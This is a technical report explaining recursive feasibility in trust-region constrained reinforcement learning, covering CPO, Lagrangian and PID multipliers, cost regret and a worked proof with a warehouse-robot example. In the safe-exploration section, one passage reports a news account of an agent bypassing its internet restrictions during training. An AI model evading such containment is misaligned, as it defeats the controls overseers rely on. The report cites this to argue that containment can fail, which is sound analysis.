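# Recursive feasibility in trust-region constrained policy optimisation: what it guarantees and what it does not

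## What is a constrained policy update, and what does recursive feasibility mean?

Constrained policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement learning methods that train a decision-making system to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost under a limit. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At every time step, the system observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a number called the reward, and the state changes. The rule that links states to actions is the policy, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

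Without constraints, the search rules out no behaviour. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give the example of an industrial robot arm that may damage itself or the plant, or harm people nearby, while learning to assemble a new product. Limiting a cost that measures such behaviour rules it out, or at least restricts it. But the robot acts on every policy produced during training, not just the final one. Recursive feasibility, a term from control engineering, means that if the current policy keeps within the limit, the next update has a solution and the policy it produces also keeps within the limit.

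### Rewards, costs and the limit

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep down. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns to each action a in each state s a probability π(a|s). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later events count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. The reward return J(π) is the expected discounted total of the rewards R, and the cost return J_C(π) is the same sum for the costs C:

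J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here E is the average over everything chance can do: the starting state, the policy's random choices and the response of the world.

A wheeled robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor, part of which is a hazard zone. It earns reward for deliveries and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step inside the zone. Achiam and colleagues similarly gave their simulated robots a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state. With γ = 0.99, the weights γᵗ add up to 100, so a policy with a 2 per cent chance of being in the zone at every step has a cost return J_C(π) of 0.02 × 100 = 2. If the cost limit d is 2.5, this policy is feasible, meaning J_C(π) ≤ d, and its cost budget d − J_C(π) is 0.5. A policy with a 3 per cent chance has a cost return of 3 and is infeasible.

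Papers scale these numbers differently. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) multiplies every return by 1 − γ, which would turn the robot's 2 and 2.5 into 0.02 and 0.025 but make no substantive difference. Under either scaling, the limit applies to an average, so a feasible robot can still exceed it on individual runs.

The feasible policies form the feasible set, and the goal is to find the policy in it with the highest reward return. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy must satisfy all of them. Linear programming finds the best policy when there are finitely many states and the transition probabilities are known. Controlling a robot with a neural network is far from meeting these conditions, so practical methods start from a policy π₀ and improve it in small steps.

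### The update and its missing data

Write πₖ for the policy after k updates. The ideal next policy is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

πₖ₊₁ = the policy π that maximises J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

D measures how far apart two policies are, and δ is the largest step allowed. The cost condition J_C(π) ≤ d makes this a constrained policy update; without it, the update would be ordinary local policy search.

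J_C(π) is hard to evaluate for a policy that nobody has run, because all the data come from πₖ. Running each candidate to count its visits to the hazard zone would mean taking the risk that the limit is meant to control. The candidate's cost therefore has to be predicted, using the advantage. For a policy π, the cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, minus the expected discounted cost of following π from s. If turning left beside the hazard zone leads to more time inside it than the robot's average behaviour there, turning left has a positive cost advantage. The reward advantage has the same form.

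Advantages are useful because of an exact identity, which Achiam and colleagues take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × the average of A_C(s, a) over the states π′ visits and the actions π′ takes,

where A_C is the old policy's advantage and earlier visits weigh more than later ones. The actions cause little trouble: one can reweight each recorded action by the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s), so that actions the new policy favours count for more. The states are another matter. Which states π′ visits depends on how the world responds to it, step after step, and the old data do not contain that.

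The standard remedy is to keep the formula but use the states that the old policy visited. This gives a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's return from the old policy's data. The surrogate is correct to first order for very small policy changes, but it can mislead for larger ones. Suppose the new policy sends the robot down an aisle that the old policy hardly used, and the far end of the aisle borders the hazard zone. The surrogate gives the far end almost no weight because the robot almost never went there under the old policy, even though it will pass there all day under the new one.

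### Trust regions

An update based on a surrogate must therefore stay close to the current policy. The simplest limit is on the distance between the old and new network parameters, which gives the standard policy gradient step when the reward is approximated linearly. But parameter changes of the same size can alter behaviour a great deal or hardly at all, so trust-region methods limit the change in action probabilities instead.

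Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the old policy turns left half of the time in some state and the new one does so 60 per cent of the time, with turning right as the only alternative, the total variation distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the same probabilities through their logarithms:

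D_KL(π′ ‖ π)[s] = Σₐ π′(a|s) log( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) )

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020. It is zero only when the two policies agree in that state, and it is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes. It is also asymmetric, so swapping the policies in the example gives a slightly different number. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation above by √(D_KL/2). In the example, this bound is just over 0.100, very close to the actual total variation of 0.1.

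The link matters because Achiam and colleagues bound the surrogate's error by a multiple of the average total variation distance, while KL divergence is easier to use in an algorithm because it is close to a quadratic function of the parameters for small steps. Capping the KL divergence therefore also caps the error. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from πₖ, averaged over the states πₖ visits, is at most δ. Because δ limits only the average, the divergence in a state that makes up 1 per cent of the visits can be as high as 100δ if the policy changes nowhere else.

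Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, made this recipe popular. Each TRPO update maximises the surrogate for reward inside the trust region. The trust region was meant to keep training stable, because neural-network policies can collapse after a single bad update. TRPO has no cost limit, and small steps alone do not keep a policy within one. When Achiam and colleagues ran TRPO on simulated robots that had to stay inside a safe area or avoid bombs, the best unconstrained behaviour broke the limits. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), keeps TRPO's trust region and adds the condition that the current cost return plus the surrogate for its change must not exceed d.

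Trust regions are still used in algorithms newer than the one that made them popular. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) applies one to policies that generate actions by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It does so for a similar reason, which is that the new policy should stay where the current estimates of action values are reliable.

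### Recursive feasibility in control

Model predictive control (MPC) operates a machine or chemical plant by replanning at each time step. The controller solves for the best sequence of inputs over the next N steps, subject to limits on the inputs and states. It applies only the first input, then solves the problem again from the new state. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) dates the concept to 1963 and its first practical successes to chemical process control in the 1970s.

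Planning this way can fail without warning, because a plan that meets every limit at one step may lead to a state from which no such plan exists at the next. The university course notes *Recursive feasibility* give a small example with two state variables, which we can read as position and speed. Both must stay between −1 and 1. The system starts at position −1 with speed 1, and the controller plans three steps ahead. With inputs of up to 0.3 in either direction, the controller keeps finding a plan throughout the simulation. With inputs limited to 0.25, it finds a plan at the first step, but once the system has moved to position −0.10 and speed 0.75, no plan meets the limits.

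From that second state, full braking takes the position to 0.55, then 0.95, then 1.10, which is over the limit. The first plan ended one step before the violation. Both variables were well inside their limits in the second state, so nothing looked wrong there.

Under Grüne's definition, an MPC scheme is recursively feasible on a set of states if the planning problem has a solution from every state in the set, and if the first input of the optimal plan always leads to another state in the set. A controller that starts in the set will therefore always have a plan. The set is usually smaller than the set of states that meet the limits. In the notes' example, the allowed states form a square of area 4, and the largest part of it in which the system can remain for ever has an area of about 2.59. From roughly a third of the allowed states, including the starting state, the system will eventually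 break the limits whatever the controller does.

Designers usually guarantee recursive feasibility by requiring each plan to end in a set of states where some permitted input always keeps the system in that set. At the next step, the controller can take the unused part of the previous plan and append one more such input. The resulting plan may be poor, but it meets the limits, so the problem has a solution.

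### From time steps to policy updates

In training, the thing that moves from step to step is the policy. The parallel runs as follows.

| In model predictive control | In constrained policy optimisation |
|---|---|
| current state of the system | current policy πₖ |
| planning problem at that state | update problem at that policy |
| one time step | one policy update |
| a state from which planning can always continue | a feasible policy |

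Control engineers had already taken a step towards the training version by applying the idea to machines that repeat a task. *Learning Model Predictive Control for iterative tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (2016) defines "recursively feasible" as feasible at all time instants of every successive iteration. Its guarantee requires a feasible first trajectory, just as the training version requires a feasible first policy. Zuliani, Balta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems*, solve one optimisation problem before each repetition and further ones at every time step within it, so in their scheme feasibility has to carry over between repetitions as well as between time steps.

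A policy update is recursively feasible if, whenever J_C(πₖ) ≤ d, the update problem at πₖ has a solution and the resulting policy satisfies J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d. If π₀ is feasible, then so is every intermediate policy, meaning every policy an update produces before training ends. Achiam and colleagues claim this for an exact form of their update, which they call "always feasible" as long as π₀ is.

In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about borrowing feasibility theory from MPC. The theory there covers policies that solve a particular control problem, and a half-trained policy may not solve any. This is a fair objection to applying the theory at each time step. It is weaker against the version here, where the update is the problem to solve and the next policy is its solution.

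Training also has an advantage in that a run can always keep its current policy, while a moving vehicle cannot simply stay where it is. The argument that the ideal update is recursively feasible is therefore very short. But the learner has to estimate J_C(πₖ) and predict J_C(πₖ₊₁), whereas Grüne's controller observes the full state and has a model accurate enough to treat as exact.

### Three claims under one word

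"Feasible" can mean that the update problem has a solution, that the new policy's true cost return is within the limit, or that the system can stay out of unsafe states from its current state. Yang and colleagues complain that work on safe reinforcement learning uses the word inconsistently, with some papers applying it to states from which the cumulative cost stays within its limit and others to states from which the system can meet its constraints forever.

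An update can have a solution and still produce an infeasible policy. The robot in the earlier example has a cost return of 2 and a limit of 2.5. If the surrogate gives a rise of 0.5 for some new policy, CPO may accept that policy, since 2 + 0.5 meets the limit exactly. But if the true rise is 0.8, the new cost return is 2.8 and the policy is infeasible, even though it satisfied every condition in the update. The next update may well have a solution too, provided that some policy in the trust region lowers the surrogate by at least 0.3. Achiam and colleagues describe how CPO can take a bad step and sometimes return to the limit through its ordinary update. When no policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint, they use a recovery step that ignores reward and only lowers cost.

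Sampling error can also make a feasible policy appear infeasible. If the robot's true cost return is 2.4 but an unlucky sample puts the estimate at 3.2, the update problem requires a reduction of 0.7. The trust region may contain no policy that achieves this reduction, in which case the algorithm treats the current policy as infeasible.

Whether the system can stay safe from its present state is a separate question. Yang and colleagues simulate emergency braking under a controller that plans five steps ahead, with no special condition on where the plan ends. By the fourth time step, the vehicle is braking as hard as it can and has not yet violated its constraint, but it can no longer avoid doing so. A cost return would not reveal this, because it averages over whole runs and does not single out the vehicle's current state. Conversely, the warehouse robot parked beside the hazard zone can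 stay out of it forever by not moving, however bad the cost return of its current policy.

Recursive feasibility of policy updates concerns whether each update can be solved and whether the policy's true cost returns satisfy the constraints, which is the main subject of the rest of this report. Avoiding unsafe states at every moment requires other methods, such as the one in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), which always preserves a way back to a known safe set. That paper states that CMDP methods, including CPO, typically ensure safety only for the final policy, whereas Achiam and colleagues claim guarantees for CPO throughout training. The exact CPO update keeps every policy feasible, but they promise only "near-constraint satisfaction" for the practical one.

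## Why should every policy in training be feasible, and not only the last?

Each update needs data from running the current policy, so a training run with 500 updates puts 500 policies to work, although the designer wanted only the last of them. If the warehouse robot trains on the real floor, an intermediate policy that drives through the hazard zone exposes real people and goods to the hazard. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore write the problem with one condition for every policy so far:

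maximise J(πₖ) subject to J_C(πₘ) ≤ d for m = 0, 1, …, k

A good final policy does not undo harm done earlier in training, and a cautious policy does not make up for a reckless one. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving overly safely in one episode does not compensate for having crashed the vehicle in the previous one.

If every intermediate policy is feasible, it is also safe to stop training at any point. Training may end early because the money runs out or the robot breaks down, and the current policy then becomes the last one. In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020) aim for a run in which every intermediate policy is safe to deploy. Without that property, someone has to test the saved policies to find a safe one, which on a physical robot means running policies that may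 be unsafe.

Some systems never stop learning, so they have no last policy. A robot that keeps adapting to new orders and shelving may never converge, so a guarantee that holds only at convergence may never apply to it. Achiam and colleagues mention a 2015 method by Bou Ammar and colleagues for lifelong learning with safety constraints, but it assumes the constraints are linear in the policy's parameters. Recursive feasibility would suit such a system better, provided its environment stays the same. If the hazard zone in the warehouse moves, the current policy can become infeasible even without an update.

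According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), keeping intermediate policies within their constraints is much harder than reaching a safe policy at the end. It typically requires extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy. Many practitioners use a simpler approach that doesn't need a safe starting policy.

### Primal-dual methods

A primal-dual, or Lagrangian, method moves the cost into the objective. It gives the cost a weight ν, called the multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise

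J(π) − ν (J_C(π) − d)

The weight works as an exchange rate: at ν = 2, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward. Since nobody knows the right rate in advance, the algorithm learns it during training. After each policy has run, it adjusts the weight in proportion to the measured violation:

ν ← max(0, ν + α (J_C(πₖ) − d))

The step size α sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while the policy is under it, but never goes below zero.

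Suppose the limit d is 25 and α is 0.01. The warehouse robot has a cost return of 20, and ν is 0 because the limit has not yet been a problem. The robot then discovers a shortcut through the hazard zone that adds 80 to its reward return and 40 to its cost return. Its cost return rises to 60, which is 35 over the limit, so ν rises by 0.35 with each update. The shortcut is worth taking as long as 80 is more than 40ν, that is, until ν reaches 2. After five updates ν is 1.75 and the robot is still taking the shortcut. The sixth update brings ν to 2.10, by which time six infeasible policies have run.

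Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the robot drops the shortcut as soon as the penalty outweighs the benefit. A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, and while the cost is still over the limit, the weight ν keeps rising, so it peaks just as the cost comes back to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, ν drifts down, and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. Because ν is a running total of past violations, its update is an integral controller, and badly tuned integral controllers are known for oscillating a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity they control. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried.

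With a larger α, such as 0.1, a single update would raise ν by 3.5 and the robot would abandon the shortcut at once. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size, the oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but the policies earned less reward, apparently because the multiplier was swinging between its extremes. The convergence proofs they cite also weigh against a larger α, because they require the multiplier to move more slowly than the policy. That requirement implies that many infeasible policies may run before the penalty takes full effect.

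CPO checks a candidate policy's predicted cost before running it, whereas a standard primal-dual method raises its penalty weight only after a policy over the limit has run. Checking first is no advantage if the predictions are poor, and Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. Lagrangian algorithms are also easier to implement and can start from an infeasible policy.

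### Cost regret

To compare methods on their conduct during training, we need a measure that covers the whole run. Cost regret adds up the amounts by which the policies exceed the limit:

cost regret = Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

Cost regret sums the violations of all the policies that collect data. If there are several costs, Milosevic and colleagues add up the violations of each. The six infeasible policies above contribute 6 × 35 = 210. A recursively feasible run that starts from a feasible policy has zero cost regret, although its policies may still do harm within the limit.

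Without the max(0, ·) in the cost regret, policies under the limit would offset those over it. After the sixth update, the robot gives up the shortcut and its cost return goes back to 20, so ν falls by 0.05 per update. Three updates later, ν is 1.95 and the shortcut is worth taking again. One policy takes it, with a cost return of 60, which raises ν to 2.30. The next seven policies have a cost return of 20 and bring ν back to 1.95. This cycle repeats, so one policy in eight is far over the limit, yet the average cost return is (60 + 7 × 20)/8 = 25, exactly the limit. The plain differences J_C(πₖ) − d therefore sum to zero over every cycle, while the cost regret grows by 35.

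Müller and colleagues call this error cancellation. They found that all the known regret bounds for primal-dual methods allowed it, so an algorithm could be unsafe in every second episode and still have zero regret. The errors cancel because these methods converge on average while the individual policies keep oscillating. The older theory's guarantee applies to a mixture, meaning a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training. In the robot's case, the mixture has a cost return of 25 once the early violations have averaged out, but the robot can still endanger anyone in the hazard zone on the eighth day.

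Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier, so that the policies themselves approach the optimum. With finitely many states and actions, they prove that regret without cancellation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero, though possibly slowly. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that the regret bound of Müller and colleagues grows as T^0.93, where T is the number of episodes, and improves the bound on lost reward to the order of √T. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 5,200 and 100 for 10,000 episodes. Neither result rules out infeasible policies during training.

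Cost regret does not distinguish one policy that is 210 over the limit from 210 policies that are each 1 over, nor does it show when costs occur within a run. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) similarly criticises the average cost over training, another common measure, and proposes tracking the longest expected series of consecutive unsafe steps. By this measure, a robot that clips the corner of the hazard zone on ten separate trips scores better than one that stays in the zone for ten steps, although both incur a cost of 10.

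### Faster multipliers

Stooke and colleagues' own remedy comes from the most widely used controller in industry, the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller. Their weight has three parts:

ν = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × accumulated violation + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each part. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary update and K_I is α. If K_I stays at 0.01 and K_P is 0.05, the jump to 60 immediately gives ν = 1.75 + 0.35 = 2.10, so one infeasible policy instead of six runs before the weight is high enough. The proportional part vanishes when the cost returns to the limit, so the accumulated part is still needed to keep the cost there. The third part is positive whenever the cost has risen, even if it is still under the limit, so it can act before a violation.

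In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional part damped the oscillations and lowered the summed violations over a wide range of K_I settings, on all four tasks for which they report this comparison. Adding the derivative part removed the overshoot in a task with a four-legged robot. These are real gains from a small change to the code, but they are observations about particular simulated tasks. The derivative part reacts only after the cost rises, so if a single update takes the cost return from 20 to 60, nothing in the formula prevents that first violation.

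Newer variants focus on tuning and delay. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control is very sensitive to its three constants and that values that work well for one task rarely suit another. Their controller continuously estimates everything that disturbs the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, and corrects for it. They report that it reduces the number of violations by up to 74 per cent and their size by up to 89 per cent.

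However, the method tolerates infeasible policies early in training by design. The controller steers towards a target that starts at the current cost and settles smoothly at the limit, because forcing the cost down at once makes the weight unstable. If training starts at a cost return of 60 that is neither rising nor falling, and the limit is 25, the target is still about 51 after one time constant of the schedule and 32 after three. This may well be the sensible way to reduce the cost when the initial policy is infeasible.

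Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that exactly solves the standard problem is zero if the policy is under the limit and the largest allowed value if it is over. Their version gives intermediate values, and it met its budget for mean cost in all six settings they tested. However, the mean can be within the budget even when some policies exceed it, as the robot's eight-policy cycle shows.

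### Safe exploration and safe convergence

Feasibility throughout training matters little if the infeasible policies harm nobody. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes made while learning a video game or a simulated task do no harm, and Chow and colleagues accept that free exploration may be fine where a simulator is available. A simulated robot can drive through a simulated hazard zone repeatedly without hurting anyone. If its final policy is infeasible, the designer can discard it and pick another, since testing also takes little effort.

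Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, say that researchers often conflate safe exploration, where the constraints must hold throughout training, with safe convergence, where only the final policy has to satisfy them. They place training in simulation and fine-tuning a language model to make it harmless under safe convergence. In such fine-tuning, the policy is the language model itself, and a bad trial reply hurts no one as long as it goes only to the software that scores it. Requiring feasibility at every update would then restrict the search without protecting anyone.

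This seems right, and it limits the case for recursive feasibility to training that has effects outside the computer. A safe-convergence problem still needs a feasible final policy, and a method that oscillates around the limit may be above it when training stops. Milosevic and colleagues trained several algorithms on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and averaged the final costs over five runs. A standard primal-dual method ended above the limit on four tasks, Stooke and colleagues' PID method on three, and CPO on five, although CPO exceeded it by less than 1 on two of those. So the results do not show that a trust region with a cost condition is more reliable for reaching a feasible final policy.

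The exemption for contained training also depends on the containment working. IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) that an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. The incident shows that training can unintentionally interact with the outside world, but it is not evidence about trust-region methods.

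Many projects involve both problems in turn. A warehouse operator can train the robot in simulation with whatever method finds a good policy, then continue training it on the real floor with a method that keeps every policy feasible. The simulated stage can supply the feasible first policy that the second stage needs, as long as the simulator is accurate enough that a policy feasible in simulation is also feasible on the floor.

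## Why does the exact update never leave the feasible set?

Starting with a feasible policy keeps the rest of a training run feasible only if no later update can produce an infeasible policy. Achiam and colleagues prove this for an exact form of their update. They derive an upper bound on the cost return of any candidate policy, using only quantities that describe the current policy or compare the candidate with it. The update accepts only candidates whose bound is at most d. The current policy always meets this condition, so the update always has a solution.

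### An example with two states

Suppose the warehouse robot has only two states, S (an aisle beside the hazard zone) and H (the zone itself). It starts in S, where it drives fast with probability p and slowly otherwise. Driving fast takes it into H with probability 0.1, and in all other cases it stays in S. A step in H costs 1, after which the robot returns to S. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the cost limit d is 0.30.

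Write V(S) and V(H) for the expected discounted cost from each state. Then

V(S) = 0.9 × [0.1p V(H) + (1 − 0.1p) V(S)]

V(H) = 1 + 0.9 V(S)

and solving the two equations gives the cost return:

J_C = V(S) = 0.9p / (1 + 0.09p)

The current policy has p = 0.2, where the cost return is 0.177. The cost return rises to 0.263 at p = 0.3 and reaches the limit at p = 0.344, so the robot could safely drive fast a good deal more often. The proof has to establish how much more often without running the new policy.

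### The performance difference identity

The proof starts with the exact identity from which the surrogate is derived. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove this identity by adding and subtracting the old policy's values along a trajectory of the new policy.

Let V be the old policy's expected discounted cost from each state, and let the new policy π′ run. At step t the robot is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, pays a cost Cₜ and arrives in sₜ₊₁. The old policy's advantage for that action is the average of

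Cₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Now add these terms over the whole run, with weight γᵗ on step t. The term γV(sₜ₊₁) from one step cancels the term −V(sₜ₊₁) from the next, which carries one more factor of γ. All that remains is the discounted total of the costs minus V(s₀). On average over runs, the first part is J_C(π′) and the second is J_C(π), so

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A_C(sₜ, aₜ) ], with states and actions from π′.

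The lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma* derive the same result one step at a time. If the robot follows the new policy for one step and the old policy from then on, its expected cost changes by exactly the average advantage at that step. Following the new policy for a second step adds that step's average advantage, discounted by γ, and each further step adds another term with one more factor of γ.

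At p = 0.2, driving fast has a cost advantage of 0.0707 and driving slowly has one of −0.0177. A policy with p = 0.3 therefore has an average advantage in S of 0.3 × 0.0707 − 0.7 × 0.0177 = 0.00884. In H the robot has no choice, so the advantage there is zero. With p = 0.3 the robot spends 97.4 per cent of its discounted time in S, and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the identity gives a rise of 10 × 0.974 × 0.00884 = 0.086, which matches the true rise from 0.177 to 0.263.

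### Replacing the new policy's states

The figure of 97.4 per cent comes from the new policy, which has not run. Write ρ_π(s) for the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Under the old policy, the share of S is 98.2 per cent. Replacing ρ_π′ with ρ_π turns the identity into the surrogate, which predicts a cost return of 0.264. The error is tiny here, but nothing so far guarantees a small error.

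Achiam and colleagues bound the error in two moves. Let ε be the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign:

ε = maxₛ | E[A_C(s, a)] |, with a from π′.

The surrogate averages the correct quantity, but over the old policy's state distribution ρ_π instead of the new policy's distribution ρ_π′. Its error before multiplication by 1/(1 − γ) is therefore at most ε times the total difference between the two distributions, Σₛ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)|.

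The second move bounds that difference by how much the policy itself has changed. If the total variation distance between the action probabilities in some state is 0.1, the change redirects at most 10 per cent of the runs passing through that state. A redirected run may never come back, so its effect can last for all later steps, whose discounted weights add up to γ/(1 − γ) relative to the present one. The redirected share also counts twice, once in the states it leaves and once in the states it enters. Together these give

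Σₛ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)| ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) × E[D_TV(π′, π)[s]], with s from ρ_π.

The average on the right uses only the old policy's states, which is the point of the exercise. The upper bound on the new cost return is then

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(s, a)] + (2γε/(1 − γ)²) E[D_TV(π′, π)[s]]

where both averages take states from ρ_π and the advantage term takes actions from π′. The right-hand side is the candidate's certified cost. Its first two terms are the surrogate and the third is a penalty for moving away from the current policy.

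For p = 0.3, ε is 0.00884 and the average total variation is 0.982 × 0.1 = 0.0982. The penalty is (2 × 0.9 × 0.00884/0.01) × 0.0982 = 0.156, so the certified cost is 0.264 + 0.156 = 0.420. This is over the limit of 0.30, so the update has to reject the policy, even though its true cost return is only 0.263.

The bound is so pessimistic because it must hold even in environments where every changed action permanently leads to different states. It allows the two state distributions to differ by 1.77, close to the largest possible value of 2, while the true difference is 0.017. In the example, driving fast changes the next state only one time in ten, and a robot that enters the hazard zone leaves it one step later. Some environments come close to the worst case. Kakade and Langford state that a two-state example can make their version of the bound exact.

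Their version applies when the new policy is a mixture, following the old policy with probability 1 − α at each step and some other policy with probability α. The robot's policy with p = 0.3 is such a mixture, with 12.5 per cent of "always fast". Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to all policies. They replaced α by the largest total variation distance in any state, and their penalty is

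(4γ/(1 − γ)²) × (largest advantage of any single action) × (largest total variation)²

Both papers state their bounds for reward, but the arguments carry over to cost if one counts it as negative reward.

Achiam and colleagues also give a KL form, which uses Pinsker's inequality to replace the average total variation with √(½ × the average KL divergence). Pinsker's inequality holds whichever policy comes first in the divergence, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for a related bound, so either direction is valid. In the example, the certified cost is 0.451 with the new policy first and 0.443 with the old one first.

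| | Value at p = 0.3 | Largest p within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| True cost return | 0.263 | 0.344 |
| Surrogate alone | 0.264 | 0.342 |
| Bound of Kakade and Langford, for mixtures | 0.357 | 0.274 |
| Bound of Achiam and colleagues, total variation | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Bound of Achiam and colleagues, KL divergence | 0.451 | 0.261 |
| Bound of Schulman and colleagues | 0.518 | 0.255 |

The surrogate is by far the closest to the new policy's true cost, and here it errs safely by overestimating it. That was luck, because in the earlier example of an aisle that the old policy hardly used, the surrogate missed nearly all of the new cost. Only the bounds hold in every environment.

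### The induction

Write Uₖ(π) for the certified cost of a candidate π when the current policy is πₖ. The exact update is

πₖ₊₁ = the policy π with the highest certified reward, subject to Uₖ(π) ≤ d

The certified reward is a lower bound on J(π) of the same form, with the penalty subtracted instead of added.

If πₖ is feasible, then J_C(πₖ) ≤ d, and πₖ is itself a candidate for the update. A policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero in every state, because the advantage is measured relative to the policy's own average in that state. The distance from πₖ to itself is also zero. Both terms that Uₖ adds to J_C(πₖ) are therefore zero, which gives Uₖ(πₖ) = J_C(πₖ) ≤ d. So πₖ satisfies the condition, and the update problem has a solution.

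Whichever policy the update returns, its certified cost is at most d. Since no policy's true cost return exceeds its certified cost,

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ Uₖ(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d

and the next policy is feasible. The same argument then applies to πₖ₊₁, so a feasible π₀ makes every later policy feasible. With several costs, each has its own bound and its own limit, and the current policy passes all of the checks at once.

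In model predictive control, the unused part of the last plan was the fallback that kept the problem solvable. Here the fallback is the current policy, and it works because the bound is exact when the policy does not change. Achiam and colleagues call their bounds "tight" in this sense only. The proof would fail if the bound included a constant safety margin of 0.05, because a feasible policy with a cost return of 0.28 would then have a certified cost of 0.33, which is above the limit.

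The proof does not depend on the objective. If the reward formula were wrong, the robot might end up with a less productive policy, but that policy would still be feasible. When the reward formula is right, the certified reward of πₖ equals J(πₖ), so the best candidate has a certified reward at least that high and the true reward return never falls. Schulman and colleagues already used this argument for reward alone.

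In practice, safety depends entirely on the cost condition. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same inequality to an update step without a cost condition. There, the inequality only limits how far the cost return could rise in one step, and that limit may be above d.

### What the proof needs

The first requirement is a feasible π₀. If the robot starts at p = 0.4, its cost return is 0.347, so π₀ itself fails the check and no other candidate is guaranteed to pass. A robot that can stand still or drive slowly has an obvious feasible starting policy, but a walking robot that incurs a cost whenever it falls may not.

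The certified cost also has to be computed from the true J_C(πₖ), the true advantages and the true average over ρ_π. Estimating the current cost return as 0.15 instead of its true value, 0.177, would understate every candidate's certified cost by 0.027. Estimates from a finite number of runs always contain some error, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

The hardest requirement in the proof is that the penalty coefficient be large enough for every candidate the update might return. Achiam and colleagues write their exact update with a coefficient β in front of √(average KL divergence) and say only that it should be "appropriate". How large β must be depends on ε, which varies with the candidate. ε is also a maximum over all states, including ones the current policy almost never visits, where even a large change hardly moves the average divergence. The cost bounds in *Constrained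 Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) have a similar gap, because they are conditional on how much the policy shifts in individual states, which the method's averaged KL limits do not control.

A safe choice for ε is the largest cost advantage of any single action in any state, because no policy's average can exceed it. Finding that number for a neural network policy requires searching a huge space of states for the worst one. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) faces a similar difficulty. Its method also steps from one feasible policy to the next, but it works directly with the network's weights and needs constants that bound how sharply each safety measure can change. Because these constants are difficult to compute exactly, the method starts from the steepest slope it observes among sampled updates. The true maximum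 may be steeper, in which case a step that looked safe might be unsafe.

Finally, the solver has to satisfy the cost condition exactly, but it does not have to find the best candidate, because the proof holds for any policy whose certified cost is at most d. If the search runs out of time, the solver can return the best certified policy found so far, or πₖ if it has found none. A poor solver therefore yields less reward, but its policies stay feasible as long as it checks the cost condition correctly.

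### How the penalised update can stall

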